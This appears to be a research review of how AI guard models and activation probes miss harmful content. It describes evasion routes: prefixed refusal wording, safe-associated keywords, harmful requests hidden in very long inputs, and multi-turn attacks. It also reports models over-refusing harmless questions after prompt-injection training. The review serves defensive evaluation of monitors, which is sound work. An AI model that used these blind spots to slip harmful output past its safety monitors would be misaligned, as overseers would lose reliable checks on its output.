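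A guard's confidence is a poor indicator of these errors. On eight ordinary tests of prompts and answers, the small Qwen3Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 2 and 9 points, but on these three benchmarks it was between 39 and 50. Llama Guard's ECE of 38.9 on ATBench is what a guard would score if it were about 90% sure of its verdicts but right only about half the time. Even AgentDoG, which has the best F1 on ATBench, has an ECE of 33.6 there. A router that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger model would therefore miss many of these errors.

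### How much of this is format?

ATBench also applies different rules from the guards, so their low scores don't show that they cannot read logs. ATBench counts an unverified post to Discord as unsafe, but the post may violate nothing on Llama Guard's list of harms.

PolicyGuard-4B's scores suggest that a missing rule lowers its performance more than an unfamiliar log does. It was trained on inputs that combine a rule with a list of an agent's actions. On DynaBench, where the input still includes a rule but much of the rest changes, it scores 72.0. On ATBench, where the input includes an agent's actions but no rule, its F1 falls to 7.1. Changing only the website has little effect. When Wen and colleagues trained it on four of their five kinds of site and tested it on the fifth, its accuracy averaged 90.8%, compared with 93.3% on the familiar sites.

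General models without safety training can also fail on trajectories. Li and colleagues prompted several to act as judges, and Qwen3-4B caught only 6.4% of the unsafe trajectories. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from which Meta built Llama Guard 3 8B, caught 89.5%, but only 47.3% of its flags were correct, compared with 49.7% for flagging at random. Safety training thus made the model flag almost no trajectories instead of nearly all of them, and neither version separates safe trajectories from unsafe ones.

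Training on trajectories helps. AgentDoG, built on a Qwen3-4B model, had a recall of 88.9% and a precision of 59.2% on ATBench, though the two share authors, which may have given AgentDoG an advantage. GPT-5.4, the best general model in that April 2026 test, had a recall of 87.1% and a precision of 68.5%.

Scores for general models also depend on the evaluation set-up. Pham and colleagues report an F1 of 66.5 for GPT-5.2 on ATBench, while Li and colleagues report 71.8. On PolicyGuardBench, Pham and colleagues report 63.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Wen and colleagues had reported 86.8 for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The newer model seems unlikely to be so much worse at the task, so the prompt or the scoring probably explains most of the gap.

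### Guards that receive a written policy

Many guards take their policy as part of the prompt, so in principle a company can enforce a new rule by pasting it in. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*. They compared five guards with the general models those guards were built from, and gave every model the full list of forbidden categories along with each user request.

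The familiar policy was the MLCommons taxonomy, a widely used list of general harms, tested on the Aegis 2.0 dataset. The unfamiliar policy covered risks specific to financial firms, such as disclosing confidential information or breaching the impartiality expected of a financial service. The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a request is unsafe.

| Guard | Guard, general harms | Guard, financial risks | Base model, general harms | Base model, financial risks |
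|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 73 | 58 | 72 | 54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77 | 65 | 83 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 84 | 65 | 82 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 84 | 70 | 84 | 80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 85 | 83 | 83 | 86 |

The base models serve as a control, since they should lose as much as the guards if the financial requests were simply harder. The three base models in the middle rows lose between 1 and 4 points, while the guards built on them lose between 12 and 19. Most of the guards' loss is in recall. ShieldGemma 2B made no false alarms on the financial requests, to the nearest percentage point, but it caught only 48% of the violations, compared with 72% for its base model.

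The pattern has two exceptions. Granite Guardian loses only 2 points, although its base model does slightly better on the financial requests. The smallest Llama Guard beats its base model, which flags almost everything and has a precision of 38%.

Comparing published guards doesn't show what in their training caused the loss, so Liu and colleagues also applied standard fine-tuning to two base models, using only Aegis. Gemma 2 2B improved from 82 to 87 on Aegis but fell from 81 to 75 on the financial requests, while Llama 3.2 1B improved on both. When the models had to name the category that a request violated, Llama's F1 rose from 17 to 80 on Aegis but fell from 19 to 2 under the new policy for financial requests. Gemma's rose from 48 to 80 and fell from 19 to 1. The prompt always included the correct categories, so the models had evidently learned the Aegis list instead of learning to use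 the list in the prompt. Liu and colleagues address this by varying the policy text during training.

The models most often missed violations of the rules that differ most from familiar ones. Averaged over seven models, including the remedied one, the miss rate was 57% for violations of financial impartiality and 54% for confidential disclosures, but only 17% for leaks of personal information. A guard would probably recognise a request for Dana Reed's address under the new policy, because general lists of harms already include leaks of personal data. The study covers only English prompts, and its financial requests differ from the Aegis ones in topic as well as in policy.

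Guard performance also varies by field. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policy documents and used language models to write unsafe examples and similar safe ones. They tested 19 guards in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. The benchmark is unrelated to PolyGuard, the multilingual guard.

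Granite Guardian 3B scored an F1 of 90.4 in finance but 63.8 in code generation. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 81.6 in cybersecurity and 13.8 in code generation. Results varied less within a domain, so a guard that did well on private messages usually did well on online communities too. Newer versions can score lower than older ones. On examples based on the GDPR, the European data protection law, Llama Guard 2 scored 64.4, Llama Guard 3 8B scored 32.7 and Llama Guard 4 scored 6.0, although the newer versions did better on social media.

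Kang and colleagues suggest that Granite Guardian does well in some areas because it was trained on formal, business-like text. That may be right, but we cannot tell from the scores whether a guard is familiar with a style of writing or covers a domain's rules. The benchmark is balanced between safe and unsafe examples, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 67, higher than many of the guards tested.

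### Conversations and very long inputs

A conversation can make detection easier. Kang and colleagues compared guards' scores on multi-turn conversations with their scores on single statements and instructions, excluding five guards whose scores were very low. Of the remaining 14, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations in the code generation domain and 13 did in cybersecurity. They attribute this to the extra context, which makes the user's intent clearer. For example, the shop employee's request looks worse once the log also contains the assistant's reminder that Dana objected.

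The activation probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini did worse. The team's synthetic multi-turn attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about cybersecurity and become malicious over several turns. Its long attacks hide a short harmful request before, after or among several code repositories, in prompts of up to nearly a million tokens. The team trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, but not on these long inputs.

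Plain averaging gives a short harmful passage almost no weight in inputs this long. Suppose each of m harmful tokens scores +6 and every other token scores −2. In an input of n tokens, the average is −2 + 8m/n, which is above zero only if more than a quarter of the tokens are harmful.

An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens matter. It first converts each token's activations into a vector y_j and then computes a weighted average:

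f = Σ_j exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

Here q determines how much weight a token gets, and v determines how harmful the token looks. This weighting is called softmax. Real probes add up several of these weighted averages.

Kramár and colleagues write that softmax attention over-triggers on long inputs. One possible reason is that a longer input is more likely to contain a harmless token with a very high value of q·y_j. The exponential can then give that token most of the weight, and if the token also scores as harmful under v, the probe raises a false alarm.

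Softmax does not prevent dilution either. Suppose that q·y_j is 5 higher for 20 harmful tokens than for the others, so each gets about 148 times as much weight. The harmful tokens then have 75% of the total weight in an input of 1,000 tokens, but 0.3% in an input of 900,000. To have half the weight, they would need a q·y_j about 4 higher than the others in the shorter input and about 11 higher in the longer one.

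The measured errors fit dilution much better than over-triggering. The first three columns of the table show the percentage of attacks missed, and the last two show the percentage of harmless inputs flagged.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Averaging probe | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
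| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 0.2 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless inputs but missed 87.9% of the long attacks. When Kramár and colleagues changed a probe trained with softmax to use only the highest-scoring token, it missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless inputs.

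A lower threshold might catch some of the missed long attacks, because Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on short inputs and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. The third row shows that an attention probe can handle long inputs after training on them, but that training cost 22 times as much.

Length also affects prompted judges, but unevenly. The small Flash Lite missed 55.4% of the long attacks, while the larger Flash did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones. The long and short attacks contain different harmful requests, so small differences are weak evidence that length matters, but the different requests are very unlikely to explain a rise from 10% to 88%.

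The probes' training data included multi-turn attacks, so the multi-turn errors have a different cause. Every detector in the table still missed more of the multi-turn attacks than of the short ones. This does not contradict Kang and colleagues, because the two sets of conversations differ. When an attack becomes malicious only near the end, an averaging probe also averages in many harmless turns. The false-alarm rates for conversations are rough because the test seems to have contained only 61 harmless conversations, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/61.

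### Changes that cost little

Some changes in conditions barely affect detection. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe updates a small memory at each token, and its training labels apply to individual passages, such as a single request or action, rather than whole conversations.

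They measure detection by partial AUROC, which counts only the part of the AUC curve where the false positive rate is at most 10%. If A is the area under that part, the score is:

partial AUROC = ½ · (1 + (A − 0.005) / 0.095)

Chance gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. This measure is stricter than ordinary AUC because it ignores detection achieved only with many false alarms.

In each row of the table, two probes score the same test passages. The matched probe was trained under the test condition, and the transferred probe was trained under the other condition.

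| Trained on | Tested on | Matched probe | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| logs generated by DeepSeek V4.1 | logs generated by Beam | 0.926 | 0.897 |
| logs generated by Beam | logs generated by DeepSeek V4.1 | 0.919 | 0.926 |
| simulated tools | real tools | 0.903 | 0.892 |
| real tools | simulated tools | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| direct requests | adversarial requests | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| adversarial requests | direct requests | 0.935 | 0.934 |

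Five of the six transfers changed the score by at most 0.012. The sixth, from DeepSeek's logs to Beam's, lowered it by 0.029. The result for tools is useful because simulating a tool's responses with a language model takes far fewer resources than building a working environment.

These experiments varied which model acted as the agent, whether its tools really ran and how the user made the request. Every log came from one synthetic campaign, with the same labelling procedure and policy on cyber misuse. Alfano and colleagues also put all conversations into Beam's chat template, so the serialization schema never changed. The study therefore did not test a switch from one agent framework's logs to another's.

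The losses were larger when the source of the data changed. A probe trained only on the synthetic campaign scored 0.937 on new campaign logs but 0.698 on logs from real deployments and outside vendors. A probe trained on a similar number of passages from all of these sources scored almost as well on the campaign logs (0.930) and much better on the others (0.836). The remaining gap suggests that the deployment and vendor logs are also inherently harder to classify. At one fixed setting, even the full probe, which was trained on all the sources, flagged 2.5% of harmless campaign logs and 6.9% of harmless deployment logs.

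Detection also declined as more text preceded a passage, both for the probes and for three language models prompted to act as judges. Alfano and colleagues do not attribute this to length alone, because late passages differ in content from early ones, and only 29 logs had passages with more than 128,000 tokens before them.

The probe outperformed the judges on passages in agent logs, scoring 0.884 while the judges scored between 0.756 and 0.781, but it lost this advantage on single prompts. On 1,750 isolated cybersecurity requests, the probe, which had learned mainly from long agent logs, scored 0.867, and the judges scored between 0.877 and 0.893.

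## How training data teach a detector to recognise format instead of harm

Alfano and colleagues' probe did better on outside logs when its training data came from several sources, so training data evidently affects which formats a detector can handle. Ordinary training can produce a detector that responds to format and ignores harm, as an example with invented numbers shows.

### A detector with two cues

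Suppose the online shop's detector can use only two cues. The content cue is whether private data goes to someone the data's owner has ruled out as a recipient. The format cue is whether the text is ordinary sentences or a tool log. In the training data, most harmful examples come from chats and most logs record routine work, so ordinary sentences predict harm. Then the shop hands its work over to agents, and most of the harm appears in logs. The table shows how often each cue points to the correct label.

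| Data | Content cue | Format cue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Source A (training) | 75% | 90% |
| Source B (training) | 75% | 80% |
| In use | 75% | 10% |

The two sources are the same size, half the cases in each are harmful, and the cues make their errors independently. ERM pools the sources, and in the pool the format cue is right 85% of the time. A detector that minimizes the average loss weights each cue by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of cases in which the cue is right:

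content: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

format: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

The detector adds a cue's weight if the cue points to harm and subtracts it otherwise. If both cues point to harm, the total is 2.83, which a sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.94. If the cues disagree, the detector follows the format cue, which has the larger weight, with 65% confidence. Its verdict therefore always matches the format cue. Its accuracy falls from 85% in training to 10% in use, but its average confidence falls only from 85% to 74%. A detector that used only the content cue would be right 75% of the time in both settings.

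This detector is the best possible by the measure that ERM uses. It would also score 85% on a test set held out from sources A and B, so the developers would get no warning. Pooling the sources hides the only clue in the training data, which is that the format cue is less reliable in B than in A while the content cue is equally reliable in both. If just over 13% of the pool resembled the data the detector meets in use, the format cue would be right less than 75% of the time overall, and the detector would follow the content cue instead.

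A neural network can use far more than two cues, and it learns some sooner than others. In experiments on images, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became easier to learn as its correlation with the label grew. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. The models' reliance on the prompt template grew over the first 40 training steps, and their reliance on sensitive words grew until about step 100. By then the models were earning nearly the maximum reward, which left little signal for learning anything subtler. These models were learning to refuse rather than to classify, but a detector could stall in the same way.

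### Sentence patterns

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a collapse much like the one in the example. They trained simple classifiers, called activation probes, to separate one harmful dataset from one harmless dataset, using the activations at the last token of each prompt in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

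The next test used two datasets that were not in the probes' training data, HarmBench and AdvBench. The training data combined harmless instructions from Alpaca with harmful requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share caught. Depending on the model and the training set, the probes caught between 0 and 31% of HarmBench and between 0.4 and 43% of AdvBench.

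Some probes did worse than random flagging. In six of the seven models, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests in HarmBench than of the harmless prompts in Dolly. For Llama 3.1 70B, it flagged 0.5% of the harmful requests and 5.4% of the harmless prompts. These probes probably learned to classify instructions as harmless, because the harmful training examples from ForbiddenQuestions were questions and the harmless ones from Alpaca were mostly instructions. Most HarmBench requests are also instructions, so the probes would tend to miss them.

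When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each request was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of HarmBench and 99% of AdvBench. The models could evidently recognise the harm, but the probes had learned to rely on something else in the activations.

Surface features were enough to do well on the original test. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84 and 100%, usually above 95%. Probes on the model's first layer, which does very little processing, scored between 94 and 98%. Neither result proves that the other probes relied on word counts, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways. But each class came from its own dataset, so recognising the dataset was enough to identify the class, as in Fomin's collection. Leave-one-dataset-out tests address this problem.

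Wang and colleagues tested what the probes responded to by having GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each request with harmless ones while keeping the sentence pattern. A question about making a weapon might become one about making bread. GPT-4o then reworded these harmless versions to change the pattern as well. The table shows the percentage of each set that the probes flagged, which should always be zero because the requests are harmless.

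| Model | Source of the requests | Harmless content, original pattern | Harmless content, new pattern |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5 | 0.0 |

The paper gives these results as accuracy but is inconsistent about which answer counts as correct. For these six combinations, accuracy was between 20.6 and 36.5% on the rewrites with the original pattern, which the paper calls "cleaned". One caption describes the probes as keeping high accuracy on cleaned malicious content. However, Wang and colleagues explain the low figures as harmless content mistaken for malicious, and the recovery after rewording as harmless content correctly identified. Accuracy here must therefore mean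 the share correctly called harmless, and the table converts it into the share flagged. If "harmful" were the expected answer, the same low figures would mean that the probes mostly passed the harmless rewrites, as they should.

The experiment did not include a set of reworded harmful requests, which is the only way to show how much a request's content contributes to the probes' verdicts. The probes also passed most harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets, so they may pass almost anything with an unfamiliar sentence pattern. Whether or not they do, sentence pattern drives the verdict.

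Individual words also affected the probes' scores. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless questions in the XSTest prompt set that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. *The Illusion of Intent* later reported that safety probes' AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. Chance is 0.5, and an AUC below 0.10 means that when a harmful prompt was compared with a harmless one, the probe rated the harmless one as more harmful over 90% of the time. Removing the words apparently left other cues that misled the probes.

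### Keywords in guard models

Guard models learn similar associations, though they don't depend on them completely. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for keywords in guards' training data with a measure called local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The score linking a word w to a label y is high when w is common among examples with that label and also makes the label more likely. In WildGuard's training data, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts were mostly questions and harmful ones mostly commands, roughly the reverse of the pattern in the probes' training data.

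Tasawong and colleagues then made meaningless strings of 1 to 100 words, drawn from the 100 words most associated with harm. These strings contain no request, so a guard should pass them. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally rejected longer strings more often, but length did not have this effect when the words were random.

The researchers also tested how words associated with safe prompts affected verdicts on 683 harmful prompts. With the largest number of such words present, WildGuard missed 20 of the prompts and NemoGuard missed 135. Based on their recall on the same benchmark, they would have missed about 5 and 40 without the words, so the words added roughly 15 misses for WildGuard and 95 for NemoGuard.

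Tasawong and colleagues link this bias to errors on ordinary benchmarks. In WildGuard's training data, words associated with safety make up 33% of a typical safe prompt, and words associated with harm 17%. The safe prompts in XSTest have a similar mix (29% and 13%), and WildGuard's precision there is 98.4%. In OR-Bench the mix is reversed (15% and 30%), and precision falls to 39.9%. The word mix may contribute to this drop, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because OR-Bench's prompts are designed to provoke unnecessary refusals and the researchers used its hardest safe prompts.

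XSTest also provides evidence against a purely keyword-based explanation. Its harmful prompts contain a larger proportion of safe-associated words than its safe prompts (36% compared with 29%) and almost the same proportion of harm-associated words. A detector that only counted keywords would miss most of the harmful prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them, so it must also use other information, such as what the words mean together.

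The obvious remedy is to remove the keywords' influence. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which keeps the keywords but destroys most of the meaning, and subtracted the guard's output on the shuffled version from its output on the original:

adjusted output = f(x) − α · λ · f(shuffled x)

Here α sets how much to subtract, and λ depends on the proportion of keywords in the prompt. The table shows WildGuard's average results over six benchmarks, with no correction and with the full correction (α = 1) for each group of keywords.

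| Correction | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 93.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| Harm-associated words | 86.3 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Safe-associated words | 95.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |

Each correction reduced one kind of error and increased the other, and the best setting raised F1 by only 1.2 points. Keywords had led the guard to correct answers as well as wrong ones, so subtracting their effect removed both. In the two-cue example, removing the format cue leaves a detector that is right 75% of the time only if it has learned the content cue, because subtraction cannot add what the detector failed to learn in training. The method is also imprecise, because a shuffled prompt still contains words that are real evidence of harm. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that removing shortcuts is not enough and that training must also encourage a guard to use meaning and intent.

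### Refusals as evidence of safety

A detector is more likely to learn to rely on refusals than on any single keyword, because a response that declines a harmful request is normally harmless. But a model can write a refusal and then provide the harmful material anyway, and a detector that relies on the refusal will miss it.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted how often refusals and harm occur together in two training sets for guards. WildGuardMix is the source of WildGuard's training data, and GR-Train was used to train GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table covers only answers to harmful prompts.

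| Label of the answer | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labelled "unharmful". Labelling every refusal harmless and every other answer harmful, without considering what the answers disclosed, would be correct for 89% of the answers in WildGuardMix and 93% of those in GR-Train. The format cue in the invented example was weaker, at 85%.

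The pattern follows from how developers produce training data. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes sending each synthetic prompt to several language models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and the team reclassified any that did not match the instruction. This produced balanced sets of refusals and compliances, but nearly all the harmful material was in the compliances.

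Feng and colleagues tested nine guards on answers that people or earlier labelling had marked as harmful. They compared each guard's verdict on the original answer with its verdict when they added a refusal sentence. The harmful content was unchanged, so the verdict should have stayed the same. They counted a failure when a guard flagged the original answer but passed it with at least one of three refusal sentences. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that refused nothing.

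The table shows the results for the 282 harmful answers in WildGuard's test set, with the added sentence at the start. All figures are percentages of those answers.

| Guard | Training data | Caught originally | Failures with refusal wording | Failures with control sentences |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
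| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

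WildGuard failed on more than half of the harmful answers it had originally caught. The two guards trained on Aegis2 data did only slightly worse with refusal wording than with the control sentences.

*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) adds 5,200 synthetic safe answers to its dataset because the original answers came from a model that often complied with harmful requests. Some of the added answers are outright refusals, and others offer different help, explain the likely consequences, give educational information or steer the conversation towards a safer topic. The training data therefore include many safe answers that respond to harmful prompts without a standard refusal.

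### From correlation to cause

The ranking of the guards fits the explanation that the training data created the shortcut. The control sentences also added text to the start of the answer, and one of them mentioned safety, but they changed only 0.7% of WildGuard's verdicts. Adding text or mentioning safety is therefore not enough to cause the failures.

A further test suggests that WildGuard responds to the refusal rather than to isolated words. Adding part of a refusal sentence that didn't express a refusal changed none of its verdicts, and it failed more often as the wording expressed a refusal more completely. It also failed when the refusal came later in the answer, on up to 59% of the harmful answers in a second test set. But Feng and colleagues tested control sentences only at the start of answers, so the failure rates for later positions have no baseline.

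These controls show what in the input changes the verdict, but not where the guard learned to respond that way, because no guard in the study was trained twice, once with harmful refusals and once without. The same limit applies to the study's later experiment, which reduced the failures by suppressing some of the guards' internal components.

Guards may inherit the habit from the general models they are built on. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general models not trained as guards. Each model compared two copies of the same answer, one of which began with an apology for not responding, and had to pick the safer copy or declare a tie. Every comparison should have been a tie, but nine of the models favoured the apologetic copy, with a margin of wins over losses between 39 and 97 percentage points. One model favoured the other copy by 49 points. When the models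 compared answers from two different systems, an apology shifted the win rate much less, by at most 15 points. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the results show that a preference for apologetic wording can arise without guard training.

Base models and size could also explain part of the ranking in Feng and colleagues' table. WildGuard is built on Mistral 7B, while Ghosh and colleagues trained their guard on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Guard 3 8B, which also comes from Llama 3.1 8B, had a failure rate of only 6.4%, close to those of the Aegis2 guards. The two GuardReasoner models learned from the same dataset, yet the smaller one failed more often. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard's failure rate averaged 6 to 7 points higher across the test sets and positions.

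The audit counts labels, which are only a proxy for wording. Under WildGuard's annotation rules, an answer that refuses and then complies counts as compliance, so some of the 8,341 harmful compliances may contain refusal sentences. The zero in the table therefore does not prove that WildGuardMix has no harmful answers with refusal wording. The correlation between refusal wording and harmlessness must be strong, but it may not be perfect.

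The comparison with Aegis2 is also not clear-cut, because the labelling rule for Aegis2 marks refusals as safe too, so its training data contain much the same association. When the safe answers are more varied, the absence of a refusal is a weaker sign of harm, but a refusal is no weaker a sign of safety. In a simple model like the two-cue example, treating a refusal as evidence of safety would still help the guard. In a real network, variety may help by making other features worth learning, but the published comparison doesn't test this.

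Training on Aegis2 does not protect a guard against every shortcut either. NemoGuard was trained on it, yet missed far more prompts than WildGuard because of safe-associated words. Each guard has its own list of such words. In WildGuard's training data, they are 3.4 times as common in safe prompts as in harmful ones (33.0% compared with 9.6%), but in NemoGuard's they are only 1.2 times as common (28.8% compared with 24.8%). NemoGuard therefore had the larger bias despite the weaker correlation in its data. Counting correlations in a training set can suggest which shortcuts to test for, but it does not predict how strongly a particular guard will use them.

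Comparing a model before and after training gives better evidence. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, made this comparison with models trained to resist prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model processes. In many of the attack examples used for such training, the attack appears late in the prompt. The researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model refused each.

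Before training, Llama 3 refused 4% of the second questions on a general knowledge test. After training with one method, StruQ, it refused 90% of the second questions but only 6% of the first. For Mistral, the refusal rate for second questions rose from 2% to 62% with StruQ and to 90% with another method, SecAlign. These high refusal rates cannot come from the base models, because they appeared only after training. However, training changed the data, the prompt format and the objective together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attacks' position.

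In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) changed only the classifier's training examples, which comes closest to a direct test of the training data's effect. Their probes use the activations of an agent that works in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications, and are meant to flag the moment just after the agent has processed planted instructions.

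In the usual training data, the harmless examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations, so they differ from the attacks in position and length as well as content. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length reached an AUC of at least 0.96 in familiar applications. Its AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the attack.

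They then added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A clean twin shows the same point in the same task as an attack, but without the planted instructions. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. The table shows the percentage of each kind that the probes wrongly flagged in applications included in the training data. Each figure is the median over six models.

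| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usual data | 57 | 96 |
| With clean twins | 22 | 89 |
| With look-alikes | 37 | 12 |
| With both | 16 | 9 |

Clean twins sharply reduced the false alarms caused by position but barely affected those caused by formatting. Look-alikes reduced the formatting false alarms the most, and somewhat reduced the position ones too. Because the classifier, the models and the tests stayed the same, the change in training data must have caused the improvement. At least for these probes, then, the correlation between format and label in the usual data was a cause of the shortcut.

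Probes trained on the full version of the new data, which also included attacks without special formatting, still flagged 96% of such attacks in familiar applications, compared with 97% for probes trained on the usual data. In applications absent from training, the new data lowered the detection rate from 89% to 58% at the default threshold. Part of that drop is due to the threshold, because the probes gave lower scores to everything in those applications.

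Even the improved probes may have learned another shortcut, which is to recognise the attacker's account instead of the attack. The simulated attacks use one attacker account per application, such as a single bank account number in the banking tasks.

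## Testing detectors on datasets they were not trained on

Researchers usually test detectors by pooling several datasets, shuffling them, training on most of the examples and testing on the rest. Every dataset then has examples on both sides of the split, so a feature that merely identifies a dataset is as useful in the test as it was in training. For example, a probe that recognises one attacker's bank account will do well on any test in which the same account appears.

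### What a random split measures

How a dataset is split into training and test prompts can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of detector. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a small language model to detect planted instructions in synthetic prompts. Its accuracy on a random split was 100%. However, Akhi had built the prompts from shared templates, and 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training, the same model with the same settings was 75.5% accurate, while flagging every prompt would have been 66.0% accurate. The detector still caught every attack of the familiar types but only 18% of the largest withheld type.

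Besides shared templates, datasets with only one label are a problem. In Fomin's collection of prompt attacks and ordinary prompts, 11 of the 17 datasets used for evaluation (he merges two of the original 18) have only one label, so a detector can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. These 11 contain 61% of the 105,034 prompts.

We can calculate from the published dataset sizes how well a classifier would do if it recognised only the source of a prompt. It would be right 90% of the time if it always gave the more common label for that source. If it used the source's share of malicious prompts as its score, its AUC would be about 0.97. It would look like an excellent detector but have no basis for judging prompts from any other source.

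### Leaving one dataset out

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, or LODO, removes this advantage. With K datasets, it works as follows:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a new classifier on the other K − 1.
3. Score every example in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn, which takes K classifiers.

Fomin tested probes on four language models, using datasets the probes had not been trained on, and compared the results with five-fold cross-validation, which randomly splits the examples into five parts and tests on each part in turn.

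| Monitored model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9, so one of the published figures is slightly off.)

Under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.912, which means it ranked a benign prompt above a malicious one in 8.8% of pairs. This was 22 times the rate under cross-validation, 0.4%. A shortage of training data cannot explain the higher error rate, because LODO removes at most 14% of the prompts at a time and five-fold cross-validation removes 20%.

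Two features of the study make the gap look smaller than it is. About a tenth of the prompts, all benign, have an exact copy in another dataset, so the classifier is sometimes tested on a prompt it was trained on. For the other three models, Fomin also chose the layer by its LODO accuracy, which slightly raises the LODO figures.

Pooling, however, could make the fall in AUC look larger. A dataset with only one label has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pools the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 may not mean the same thing in each. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Part of the fall in pooled AUC may therefore come from scores that shift between datasets rather than from a failure to rank prompts within each one.

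### The spread between datasets

Six of the datasets have an official test set, which allows a direct comparison for the Llama probe. The figures are percentages, and the last two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy, source included in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safeguard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
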